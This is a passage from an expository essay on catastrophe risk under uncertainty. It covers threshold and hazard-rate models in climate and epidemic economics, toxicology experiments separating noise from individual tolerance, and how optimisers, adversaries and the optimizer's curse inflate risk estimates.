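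The best policies differ accordingly. For the threshold model without delay, Liski and Salanié prove a result that Tsur and Zemel first obtained in 1994, but under weaker assumptions. A planner who starts at a low level explores up to a certain point and stops. A planner who has inherited a higher level often does best to stay there, because further exploration isn't worth the risk and a retreat would give up benefits without making anything safer.

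Both approaches use a hazard rate, but the hazard-rate approach assumes it, while the unknown-threshold approach derives it from beliefs about the threshold. Liski and Salanié argue that this seemingly harmless choice greatly affects what the planner can learn. They read the hazard-rate approach as assuming that a catastrophe is already on its way, so the planner can only prepare for it or delay it. In the unknown-threshold approach, the absence of a catastrophe proves that the past was safe.

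That reading of the hazard-rate approach is a little narrow. A dam that a random flood could destroy in any year has a hazard rate, and we can accept this without believing that its collapse is already under way. The contrast in what we can learn from survival still holds.

### Learning where a climate threshold isn't

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, studied how a policymaker should tax carbon while learning about a climate threshold from the system's response in each period. The working-paper version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), gives the details. Their model extends DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and climate, by adding a threshold temperature beyond which the climate behaves differently permanently. In the model, the threshold is equally likely to be any temperature between the highest one reached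 so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C, so the risk follows the same arithmetic as the robot's move from 50 to 60 cm. At 1°C of warming, a further tenth of a degree carries a 3.1% risk of crossing the threshold. At 3°C the risk is 7.9%, because the range that could still contain the threshold is narrower.

Lemoine and Traeger considered two kinds of tipping point. One makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so doubling the gas in the air eventually causes 4, 5 or 6°C of warming instead of 3°C. The other reduces how much of the gas oceans and forests remove from the air.

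| | Best carbon tax in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| No tipping point | about $10 | 3.3°C |
| Strongest sensitivity tipping point | $13.50 | 2.8°C |
| Strongest carbon-sink tipping point | $14 | 3.0°C |

These figures assume that warming never crosses the threshold, so the lower peaks result only from the policymaker's caution. The figures depend heavily on where the policymaker thinks the threshold might be. If the highest possible threshold is 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the tax in 2015 rises to as much as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As this upper limit rises, the best policy approaches the one for a world without a threshold, because each additional tenth of a degree of warming crosses a smaller share of the threshold's possible locations.

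The corner in the robot's risk curve reappears in this model. An extra tonne of emissions brings much more risk of tipping if it pushes the temperature to a new record than if it leaves the temperature just below one. When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy held the temperature constant at the edge of the explored region for most of a century. This plateau disappeared when they restored the delay, because the temperature keeps responding to past emissions and a policymaker can't hold it at a chosen value. It peaks only after the carbon dioxide concentration has begun to fall.

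They also asked whether a policymaker should treat a guessed probability like a measured one. Year-to-year variation in temperature is noise with a long historical record, but they admit that the spread of possible thresholds is a guesstimate. In the middle version of the sensitivity tipping point, a policymaker extremely averse to poorly known probabilities would set the tax about 6% higher in 2015 and 12% higher in 2050. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, again found that this aversion raises the best tax. For such a policymaker, the source of a probability matters even in a single decision, although the effect here is modest.

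### When the fall comes later

The threshold models so far assume that the planner finds out at once whether a step was safe, which is unrealistic for many real hazards. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have begun a catastrophic melting that nobody can yet detect.

Liski and Salanié model such cases by putting a random delay between the crossing of the threshold and the catastrophe. They illustrate this with a skater moving away from the shore onto thinner and thinner ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, the ice breaks some time later, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the skater is by then. In the model, the planner can't hear the crack and learns only whether the ice has broken. They use "legacy" to mean the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far.

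The robot at 50 cm can show how the legacy changes. Suppose it moves to 60 cm as before, with a 20% chance of passing the critical point, but passing it now only starts a crack in the floor, which gives way after ten minutes on average. Like Liski and Salanié, let the delay follow an exponential distribution, so that a cracked floor is equally likely to break in any minute. After t minutes without a fall, the legacy is

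0.2e^(−t/10) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−t/10))

The numerator is the chance that the floor has cracked but not yet broken, and the denominator is the total chance of surviving this long. The legacy is 20% on arrival, 8.4% after ten minutes, 1.2% after half an hour and 0.06% after an hour. Standing still at 60 cm is therefore dangerous for a robot that has just arrived but almost safe for one that has been there for an hour. The robot's catastrophe probability now depends on its history as well as on x.

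How much the planner learns by waiting depends on how long the delay is. If the average delay were 500 years, 50 quiet years would only reduce a legacy of 20% to 18.4%.

With a legacy to consider, the planner has two worries. A further step might trigger a catastrophe, and it might make one that is already coming more severe. In the case where Liski and Salanié's planner moves steadily forward and then stops, the best stopping point satisfies

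B = d × [(1 − π)hD + πD′]

B is the benefit of going one unit further and π is the legacy. D is the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and D′ is how much that loss grows with each further unit. The hazard h is the chance per unit of distance that the threshold lies just ahead, given that it doesn't lie behind, and d is a discount for the delay. If the legacy is zero, only the risk of triggering a catastrophe counts, as in the unknown-threshold approach. If the legacy is one, only the extra severity counts, as in the hazard-rate approach. (The match with older hazard-rate models is incomplete. In many of them a retreat also makes the catastrophe less likely to arrive each year, while in this model nothing can slow it down once a step has triggered it.)

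The direction of the best policy depends on two hypothetical levels. The exploration limit is the level at which the planner would stop if sure that no catastrophe was coming, and the bracing level is the one it would aim for if sure that one was.

If the exploration limit is below the bracing level, a higher legacy makes the planner bolder. Retreating would do little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe, so it makes sense to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. They simulate an epidemic in which too many infections might cause the health system to collapse, with a planner who puts a high value on economic output. In the model's units, infections start at 32, the exploration limit is 50 and the bracing level is 110. The planner lets infections rise to somewhere between 50 and 110, and a higher initial legacy leads to a higher level. In a similar model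 of carbon emissions, a large enough legacy leads the planner to emit without limit and trigger the catastrophe with certainty.

If the bracing level is the lower one, the planner may stop exploring and later resume. A high legacy is then a reason to retreat, because a catastrophe would do less harm at a lower level. While the planner waits there, no new step adds to the legacy, and each quiet period reduces it. Eventually the risk of an approaching catastrophe is too low to justify the retreat, and the planner moves forward again. If the earlier maximum was below the exploration limit, the planner continues past it to the limit. If it was above the limit, the planner returns to the earlier maximum and stops. In a simulated epidemic of this kind, starting from 230 infections, the best policy is a complete lockdown followed by a gradual return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the initial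 legacy is higher.

Neither of the older approaches explains such a pause, because in both the planner has no reason to wait. The planner learns nothing by waiting if the risk is pure noise, and doesn't need to wait if it is immediately clear whether the last step was safe.

Liski and Salanié suggest that differences in perceived legacy could explain why Sweden adopted a lenient policy in the COVID-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway tried to suppress the virus early. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they interpret as a belief in a high legacy. The explanation fits only loosely, because a high legacy in their model can justify either fatalism or a stricter lockdown, depending on which of the two levels is lower, and they present no measurements of what the three governments believed.

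### A threshold that only raises the odds

A hazard can also combine ignorance and noise in sequence. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), crossing an unknown tipping point raises the arrival rate of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed positive value. The decision-maker can't see the crossing. The state is a stock of past actions, such as accumulated pollution, and it never shrinks, so the decision-maker can't retreat as Liski and Salanié's planner can.

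Two pollution histories can lead to the same stock but to different beliefs about the tipping point. If most of the pollution is old, any crossing probably happened long ago, and survival since then is good evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead, whereas survival is almost no evidence of this if most of the pollution is recent. A regulator therefore can't estimate the risk from the current stock alone, unless pollution has followed a planned path from which the history can be worked out.

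Guillouet and Martimort show that surviving for a while without a catastrophe should make a decision-maker more careful, because it gives them more reason to think that the tipping point lies ahead and that restraint can still delay crossing it. Someone who believes the tipping point has probably passed has little reason for restraint, since further actions can't change the catastrophe's arrival rate.

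In one example, the tipping point lies either at the very start, with a probability of 90%, or at a stock of 10. A person who ignored the future would act at a rate of 2 throughout. The best initial rate is 0.59 if the tipping point is known to be at 10, but 1.85 if there is a 90% chance that it has already been passed. As time goes by without a catastrophe, the probability that the tipping point has been passed falls to 50% after 2.2 of the model's time units and to about 6% after 4.9. From then until the stock reaches 10, the decision-maker who began uncertain acts more cautiously than one who knew the tipping point's location from the start.

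They also find an opposing effect. When the possible tipping points span a range and the stock nears the top of it, the decision-maker becomes almost certain that the tipping point has passed, so caution loses its value again.

### Who decides what counts as noise?

In all these models, someone first has to sort the uncertainty into noise and ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory (noise) if not. They defend the split as practical because it shows where further research could help.

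On this definition, the same uncertainty can be reclassified when somebody builds a better model. A die roll is random in any model that leaves out the motion of the die, but *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that it is deterministic given enough microscopic information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, crediting Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen with the observation that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and describes the boundary as the analyst's choice.

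In earthquake forecasting, a simple model leaves out many of the effects that make the ground shake more in one place than another, so they appear as random scatter. A more detailed model includes more of these effects, which reduces the scatter but gives scientists more to be unsure about. According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, simplifying a model therefore increases aleatory uncertainty and reduces epistemic uncertainty.

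A US committee on seismic hazard insisted on treating uncertainty from noise separately from uncertainty from ignorance. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies judged that handling uncertainty would take up much, if not most, of the effort in any study that followed the committee's advice. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) report in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineering calculations still often mix the two kinds, although the theory is well understood.

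One of their examples shows that mixing noise with ignorance can hide a risk that many structures share. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normal and independent, the probability of failure is 0.27%. But engineers estimate those means and standard deviations from limited data. If the true mean strength is 45, the probability of failure is 1.0%, and if it is 55, the probability is 0.06%. An engineer who thinks 45 and 55 equally likely could report the average, 0.54%. That would be reasonable for one structure, but a hundred structures built from the same batch of material would all have the higher risk or all have the lower one. Nuclear engineers show the uncertainty in their estimates separately by drawing several fragility curves instead of one, each giving the chance of failure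 at different strengths of shaking.

Calling an uncertainty noise or ignorance doesn't change how the losses will cluster. In a model of the K5's accident that leaves out the loose bricks, the skid is noise, and an analyst might treat the next robot's skid as an independent event. Adding the bricks to the model makes the skid predictable. If the bricks are still loose, the next robot to take the same path is likely to skid in the same place, whichever model the analyst uses.

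## Can experiments tell noise from hidden thresholds?

Toxicologists have long disagreed about whether a smooth risk curve hides sharp thresholds, and they can test this on animals. If they give groups of fish increasing doses of a poison, the share that dies rises along an S-shaped curve. They usually fit this curve with probit analysis, which assumes that lethal doses are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

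Two theories explain the curve's shape. Under individual tolerance, each animal has its own lethal threshold, and it survives any smaller dose and dies from any larger one. The curve shows how these thresholds are distributed across the population, and an animal's fate at a given dose is uncertain only because we don't know its threshold. Under stochastic death, all the animals share one threshold, and a dose above it gives each of them the same chance of dying, so which ones die is random.

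Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, argue that individual tolerance became the standard account through sixty years of repetition, without rigorous tests. Its supporters' favourite early example was an experiment in which researchers slowly infused cats with the heart drug digitalis until their hearts stopped. The fatal doses fitted the expected curve, but nobody could check whether the same cat would have needed the same dose on another day.

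### What a second dose can show

A dose that kills 50 out of 100 fish is compatible with both theories. Newman and McCloskey imagine letting the survivors recover and then repeating the dose. Under individual tolerance, the 50 survivors are the fish that can withstand this dose, so nearly all of them should survive again. Under stochastic death, they were lucky the first time, and about 25 should die.

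The answer matters when a river receives the same toxic discharge several times. If the first discharge kills half the fish because they have less tolerance than the rest, the survivors can withstand the later ones and the population stays at half. If death is random, the population halves with every discharge. Zhao and Newman (2007) point out in *The Theory Underlying Dose–Response Models Influences Predictions for Intermittent Exposures* that only the strongest discharge matters much under individual tolerance, whereas every discharge counts under stochastic death. Economists' unknown-threshold and hazard-rate models differ in the same way.

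Both theories could also be partly true. Suppose that the dose needed to kill an animal on a given day depends on a lasting tolerance and on a random part that changes from day to day, both normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. This is the robot with a poor map and poor brakes again. If lasting differences make up a share r of the total variance, a repeat of a half-lethal dose kills this fraction of the survivors:

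1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

| Share of variance from lasting differences | Survivors killed by the second dose |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure chance) | 50% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 23% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 100% (pure individual tolerance) | 0% |

Even if chance plays a fairly small part, a noticeable number of survivors will die in the second round. Those deaths can therefore rule out individual tolerance alone as the explanation, but lasting differences between individuals may still account for most of the variation.

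### Fish and amphipods

Newman and McCloskey first tested an effect that wears off. They put 40 zebrafish into a solution of the anaesthetic benzocaine, timed how long each fish took to fall into a stupor, and repeated this four times at weekly intervals. Some fish consistently took longer than others. If chance alone determined the times, the order would have changed at random from trial to trial. After adjustment for weight and for differences between trials, differences between individual fish accounted for about 72% of the remaining variation.

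Their experiments with lethal doses came out differently. They put 360 mosquitofish into strong salt water and 160 into a weaker solution. After six days they returned both groups to fresh water, but fish from the strong solution kept dying for weeks, until 56% were dead. None died in the weaker solution. After at least four weeks of rest, survivors from both groups went into strong salt water, and many in each group died. Those that had been in strong salt water before lasted only about 11% longer than the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

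The second exposure lasted 16 days instead of six, and a fish that can withstand six days of salt may not withstand 16, so deaths late in the second exposure don't count against individual tolerance. But if tolerances were fixed, the survivors of the first exposure would have been the hardiest 44% of their group. The survivors' median survival time in the second exposure should have been roughly 40% longer than that of the other fish, based on the survival curve Newman and McCloskey fitted.

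The first exposure might also have weakened the survivors enough to cancel their natural advantage. This is plausible for salt, because fish kept dying for weeks. It is less plausible for pentachlorophenol (PCP), a pesticide that Newman and McCloskey tested in the same way, with 300 fish in a lethal concentration for a day and 150 in a weaker one. The first exposure killed 42% of the 300, but the deaths stopped within eight hours of its end, and only an estimated 0.1% of the absorbed poison remained after the four-week rest. The survivors again had no detectable advantage in the second exposure. Newman and McCloskey concluded that neither theory explains all the results.

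Zhao and Newman used a small freshwater crustacean, the amphipod *Hyalella azteca*, and added a group that had not previously been exposed to the poison. In each experiment, 120 animals received a lethal concentration, 60 a weaker one and 60 clean water. After a recovery period, all the survivors received the lethal concentration. They ran the experiment twice with copper sulfate and twice with sodium pentachlorophenol, a salt of PCP.

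| | Copper sulfate | Sodium pentachlorophenol |
|---|---|---|
| First lethal exposure | 13.5 and 13 hours | 10 and 12 hours |
| Recovery period | 14 days | 10 days |
| Lethal group dead before the second exposure | 51% and 42% | 46% and 52% |
| Difference between groups in the second exposure | not significant (p = 0.26 and 0.33) | not significant overall (p = 0.24 and 0.81) |

The copper results favour stochastic death. With sodium pentachlorophenol, the animals that had already survived a lethal exposure died more slowly at first, and the groups converged later. Zhao and Newman therefore analysed the first 14 or 16 hours separately. By the end of that period, the comparison groups had lost about the same share of their animals as the lethal-exposure group had lost before its second exposure. Individual tolerance predicts almost no deaths among the survivors in this period, but 25–30% of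 them died. This was fewer than in the comparison groups, and the difference was significant in one experiment (p = 0.03) and narrowly short of significance in the other (p = 0.06).

Zhao and Newman concluded from this that chance dominated and individual tolerance played at most a minor role, which seems too strong. In the simple mixture model above, a second-round death rate of 25–30% implies that lasting differences between individuals account for about 60–70% of the variance. This estimate is rough because each experiment had only about 60 survivors, but the deaths look more like a mixture of chance and individual tolerance than like chance with a small correction for tolerance.

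### One model for both theories

In 2011, Jager, Albert and colleagues, in *General unified threshold model of survival*, combined the two theories in a model known as GUTS. A poison causes damage, D, which the body gradually repairs. Each animal has a threshold z, and once its damage exceeds z, its hazard rate rises in proportion to the excess:

h = b × (D − z)

The constant b is the killing rate. If all animals have the same threshold z, the model reduces to stochastic death. If z varies between animals and b is infinite, the model reduces to individual tolerance, in which each animal dies as soon as its damage passes its own threshold. If z varies and b is finite, the model combines the two.

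Estimating that mixture takes a lot of animals. Ashauer, Albert and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling survival*, simulated deaths from the insecticide malathion with both mechanisms at work, then tried to recover the settings from the simulated data. With 20 animals per concentration, some of the estimates were poor. With 100 they were reasonable, although the spread of the thresholds was still uncertain in several cases. Researchers therefore usually fit the two limiting cases separately and compare them. Under constant exposure, animals keep dying if death is stochastic, while deaths level off under individual tolerance. But if the poison breaks down in the water without anyone noticing, stochastic deaths will level off too, so even a clearly better fit can be misleading.

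Incomplete recovery causes a deeper problem. Ashauer, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Death Dilemma and Organism Recovery in Ecotoxicology*, return to the 50 fish that survived the first dose. If 25 die from the second, chance may have killed them after a full recovery. Alternatively, each fish may have a fixed threshold, and damage left over from the first dose pushed 25 of them past it. Ashauer and colleagues consider only one result unambiguous, the survival of all 50, which points to individual tolerance. (Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the first dose had made the fish more resistant.)

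Both limiting cases adequately fitted survival data for 14 chemicals and the freshwater amphipod *Gammarus pulex*, mostly from experiments with repeated one-day doses. For every chemical, the estimated repair was slower under the individual-tolerance version. The same deaths can thus come from slow repair and widely spread thresholds, or from fast repair and nearly identical thresholds.

A longer rest between doses helps, but damage may remain after the poison has left the body. In *Landscape complexity and agricultural pressure at the habitat-level scale*, Sowa, Ziółkowska and Filipiak (2026) gave ground beetles two equal doses of the insecticide Mospilan ten days apart. Survival was 35% after the first dose and 22% among the beetles dosed again. Neither theory predicts a higher death rate the second time if the beetles have fully recovered. Sowa and colleagues attribute the increase to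 slow recovery from a very high dose.

### The beetle dispute

An earlier beetle study by Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, started an open argument between the two camps. They collected 480 ground beetles, half from unsprayed meadows and half from oilseed rape fields that farmers regularly sprayed. They put a droplet of the insecticide Proteus, dissolved in acetone, on 160 beetles from each habitat and repeated the dose twice, at intervals of about a month. Before each repeat, they randomly moved half of the survivors to a comparison group that received only acetone, so they could see how many beetles would have died without another dose.

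| Round | Meadow beetles: insecticide | Meadow beetles: acetone only | Rape-field beetles: insecticide | Rape-field beetles: acetone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54% of 160 died | 18% of 40 | 28% of 160 | 13% of 40 |
| Second | 19% of 37 | 14% of 37 | 33% of 58 | 16% of 57 |
| Third | 7% of 15 | 27% of 15 | 12% of 17 | 9% of 22 |

The meadow beetles' falling death rate fits individual tolerance. The rape-field beetles died at similar rates in the first two rounds, as stochastic death predicts. Sowa and colleagues still attribute both patterns to individual tolerance, arguing that farmers' spraying had already killed the most sensitive beetles in the rape fields and left survivors so alike that their deaths only looked random. The third round adds little because only one beetle died in one insecticide group and two in the other.

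Their explanation for the rape fields is incomplete. If a beetle's threshold is fixed and it has fully recovered from one dose, it must survive an identical dose, however similar the beetles' thresholds are. But 33% died in the second round, twice the rate in the acetone group, so either chance or leftover damage must have contributed.

Ashauer (2024), in *Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”*, objected to the part of the study that used GUTS. The software draws straight lines between the exposure values it receives. Because of how Sowa and colleagues had entered the doses, the second and third began a day early in the model and were three times as large as the first. In Ashauer's corrected analysis, stochastic death fitted better for both habitats, but not by enough for him to reject individual tolerance. Repairing 95% of the damage in the model also took 174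 days for meadow beetles and 638 days for rape-field beetles under individual tolerance, compared with about two and eight days under stochastic death. Ashauer added that more than 100 data sets have not consistently supported either theory.

He also suggested that small beetles might have died first because they received more insecticide per gram of body weight, which would be a reason to doubt that the beetles differed in their physiology. But a beetle that stays small has a lower threshold for the same droplet every time, so its size is a form of individual tolerance when we predict the effect of a second dose.

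In *Rebuttal to Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”*, Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024) maintained that the death rates alone prove their case and that they had added GUTS only because the reviewers and editor asked for it. They denied that the later doses were three times as large, pointing to a graph in which all three peaks have the same height. But the later peaks rise over a full day before falling over half a day, while the first only falls. Each later peak therefore has three times the area, which measures total exposure, as Ashauer had calculated. Sowa and colleagues have a better point when they call the repair times unrealistic and a product of the model's assumptions, since nobody measured any repair.

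Their main argument is evolutionary. If death from poison were random, they argue, insects could not evolve resistance, and "survival of the luckiest" would replace survival of the fittest. They recommend removing stochastic death from GUTS. But resistance can evolve as long as inherited differences change the odds of dying. A gene that reduced the chance of death from 50% to 40% would spread under repeated spraying, even if chance determined each death. In their original paper, Sowa and colleagues accept that deaths are stochastic among genetically identical animals such as cloned water fleas.

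### When nobody can repeat the experiment

Researchers have to expose the same individuals to the same danger again and see whether the same ones survive to separate noise from hidden thresholds. Toxicologists can do this because they have hundreds of animals and can accept that many will die. Operators with one robot at one ledge can repeat a run only if it ended safely.

Suppose it is unclear whether the robot's risk of falling comes from its brakes or its map. A robot with perfect brakes can't fall where it has already stood, so each safe repeat run raises the odds that the risk comes from the map. If the risk on the first run was 50%, each safe repeat doubles those odds, but if it was 0.1%, doubling them takes about 690 safe repeats. A fall on a repeat run would destroy the robot, but it would point to the brakes, provided that the floor had not cracked on an earlier run.

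A harmless substitute for the catastrophe may provide some of the missing evidence. Newman and McCloskey got five readings from every zebrafish because the fish recovered from their stupor each time, and the robot's operators can measure its skids on open floor. But the substitute has to behave like the catastrophe. Newman and McCloskey found strong lasting differences between fish when they measured the reversible stupor, but almost none when they measured deaths from salt and PCP in another species.

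## What happens when an optimiser or an adversary chooses the state?

In the examples so far, whoever chose the target did not know how far the robot would skid or exactly where the ledge was. The catastrophe probability p(x) is an average over everything random or unknown, so it gives the true risk of a chosen state only if the choice is independent of those things. The choice may not be independent if an opponent wants the robot to fall, or if a planning program searches thousands of routes for the one with the best score.

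### Before or after the skid

Suppose the floor has narrow slots across it instead of a ledge. Each slot is 2 mm wide and there is one every 2 cm, so slots cover a tenth of the floor. A robot that stops with its front wheels in a slot tips over and breaks. With a noise width of 2 cm, the skid spreads the robot's stopping points so evenly that its risk is 10% wherever it aims.

An opponent may now shift the target by up to 1 cm. If the robot skids after the shift, the opponent gains nothing, because the risk at the new target is also 10%. But an opponent who learns the length of the skid before choosing the shift can put the robot in a slot on every run, since no point on the floor is more than 9 mm from one. A friend with the same information could keep the robot out of the slots on every run. Once the length of the skid is known, each target is either safe or catastrophic, so a small shift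 can again make the difference between the two.

How much the opponent gains depends on the shape of the hazard. At a straight ledge, an opponent who can push the target forward by up to 1 cm should always push it the full distance. This raises the risk at 96 cm from 2.3% to 6.7%, whether or not the opponent has seen the skid. Seeing the skid in advance helps most when there are many separate hazards to choose from.

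An opponent who knows a fixed fact that the safety assessor is unsure of has the same advantage as one who can see random noise before acting. Suppose a robot with perfect brakes can visit any of 100 ledges, and the mapped position of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the robot stops 4 cm short of the marked position, the assessor calculates a risk of 2.3% for every ledge. But there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 ledges is 4 cm or more closer than the map shows. If there is one, an opponent who has surveyed the building can send the robot to it. The assessor's 2.3% is correct only if whoever chooses the ledge knows no more than the assessor.

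Let f(x, u) be 1 if state x is catastrophic when the random or unknown facts are u, and 0 otherwise. An opponent who must choose x before learning u can achieve a risk of at most the maximum of p(x) over x, where p(x) is the average of f(x, u) over u. An opponent who learns u first can achieve a risk of up to the average over u of the maximum of f(x, u) over x, which is never smaller. These maximum risks are 10% and 100% for the slots, and 2.3% and 90% for the ledges.

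### A search through 10,000 routes

A search can lead to catastrophe even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a program ranks 10,000 routes to the floor below by speed. All but one use the ramp. The other goes over the ledge, and it ranks first because falling is quick and the ranking doesn't account for damage. A route picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being the catastrophic one. If the program draws several different routes at random and picks the fastest, the risk grows in proportion to the number drawn.

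| Routes compared | Chance that the winner is catastrophic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The routes are the same in every row. The 0.01% applies to a route picked at random, and we can infer little from it about the route a search selects unless we also know how the score relates to the danger. If the catastrophic route had the lowest score, comparing even two routes would eliminate the risk.

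Comparing more routes can make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose 99 safe routes are faster than the catastrophic one over the ledge. The program then picks the catastrophic route only if it draws that route and none of those 99. The chance of this is about 0.37% when the program compares 100 routes. With 1,000, it falls to about 3 in a million, because the program almost certainly finds a faster safe route.

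Filtering out dangerous routes before the search can still leave a high risk that the search picks a catastrophic one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 routes are catastrophic and that all of them are faster than any safe route. A risk model passes every safe route and catches 99% of the catastrophic ones, missing each of them independently. About one catastrophic route gets through, so a random route from the filtered list has a risk of about 0.01%. But the fastest route on that list is catastrophic whenever the model misses at least one, which has a 63% chance of happening. To reduce the fastest route's risk to 0.01%, the model could miss only one catastrophic route in a million.

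### The optimizer's curse

The route score was badly wrong about one danger. A search can also mislead when every estimate is unbiased and the errors are random. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even then, people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, because they tend to choose options whose value they have overestimated.

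Suppose a robot can stop at any of several places, each with a true safety margin of 4 cm. The operators measure every margin with a random error of 2 cm and choose the place with the largest reading. The robot also skids with a noise width of 2 cm, so its true risk is 2.3% at every place. The next table gives the average overestimate, using Smith and Winkler's figures as Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces them in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*.

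| Places compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average reading at the chosen place | Risk calculated from that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 cm | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.1 cm | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.7 cm | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.1 cm | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 cm | 0.02% |

With ten places, the calculated risk is more than a hundred times too low. The operators could widen s to 2.8 cm to allow for the measurement error, but this would raise the calculated risk to only 0.6%. Their choice of place does no harm here, because all the places are equally safe, but the underestimate does harm if they rely on the 0.02% when deciding whether to run the robot at all.

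The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is either right or too high on average.

The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the error to their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

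The bias is also smaller when errors are shared. If one badly calibrated sensor adds 3 cm to every reading, every margin looks 3 cm too large, but the search can't select for the error because it is the same everywhere. With the fleet of robots, by contrast, shared errors were the dangerous kind.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose the operators know that margins in this building average 4 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Since the measurement error has the same standard deviation, Bayes' rule gives the reading and the prior average equal weight. The largest of ten readings will average 8.4 cm, and its corrected value will average 6.2 cm, which is also the average the operators will get if they measure the chosen margin again.

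The correction can change which place is chosen if some readings have smaller errors than others. Suppose place A has a reading of 8 cm with an error of 3 cm, and place B has a reading of 6 cm with an error of 1 cm. The corrected margins are 5.2 cm for A and 5.6 cm for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower reading.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities come from. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that could withstand the largest error before falling below it. If the robot needs a margin of at least 3 cm, A's reading could be wrong by up to 1.7 times its stated error and B's by up to 3 times, so this method also selects B. It needs no prior, but it doesn't correct the reading either, so the operators would still report an inflated margin.

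The choice of prior matters a lot when a catastrophe is possible. An analyst who suspects that a few of the 10,000 routes go over the ledge, and that those would be the fastest, will distrust an unusually fast winner. If the analyst has never thought of the ledge, they will still send the robot over it after shrinking the winner's estimated speed a little toward the average.

### Capping the chooser

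Another approach limits how selective the choice can be, whatever the chooser wants or knows. It grew out of a puzzle about the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding the best plan under linear constraints, which is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on certain contrived inputs. Spielman and Teng explained the difference with "smoothed analysis", in which an adversary picks the worst input it can and random noise then changes it slightly. That change is enough to stop the contrived inputs from taking exponentially long.

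In the more recent version, the adversary directly chooses a probability distribution, within limits. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) calls a distribution σ-smooth if its density never exceeds 1/σ times that of a uniform baseline, where σ is unrelated to the noise width s. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) allows any fixed baseline. At σ = 1 the adversary must draw from the baseline itself, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears.

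The cap on risk follows at once. If no state can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under the baseline, then neither can any set of states, including the set of all catastrophic ones:

risk ≤ (baseline share of catastrophic states) / σ

In the example of the 10,000 routes, 0.01% of the states are catastrophic, so the cap is 1% at σ = 0.01 and 10% at σ = 0.001. At σ = 0.0001 it reaches 100% and rules nothing out. In general, the cap is useful only while σ is larger than the share of states that are catastrophic. If half of the floor lies beyond the ledge, even σ = 0.5 gives no protection.

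These numbers match the search because the best of 100 random routes can be catastrophic only if at least one of the 100 is. Its risk is therefore at most 100 times the baseline share, however the routes are scored. By the same argument, picking the best of k random draws is always σ-smooth with σ = 1/k.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove something close to the converse. Suppose an adversary picks uniformly from its favourite 1% of routes, so σ = 0.01. We can get the same distribution by drawing k routes at random and picking one at random from those in the favoured 1%. This fails only if none of the draws are in that 1%, which has probability 0.99^k, or about 0.7% for 500 draws. A σ-smooth adversary is therefore roughly as dangerous as someone who chooses from a few times 1/σ random draws.

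The result also covers adversaries who adapt to everything that has happened before. The cap then applies to each round separately, so the risks accumulate. A cap of 1% per round allows a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 rounds.

The definition is of limited use for physical hazards, partly because any σ-smooth distribution must give zero probability to a set of states that never occurs under the baseline. For example, if the baseline is last year's deliveries and an optimiser chooses a kind of route that nobody used last year, its choice is not σ-smooth for any value of σ.

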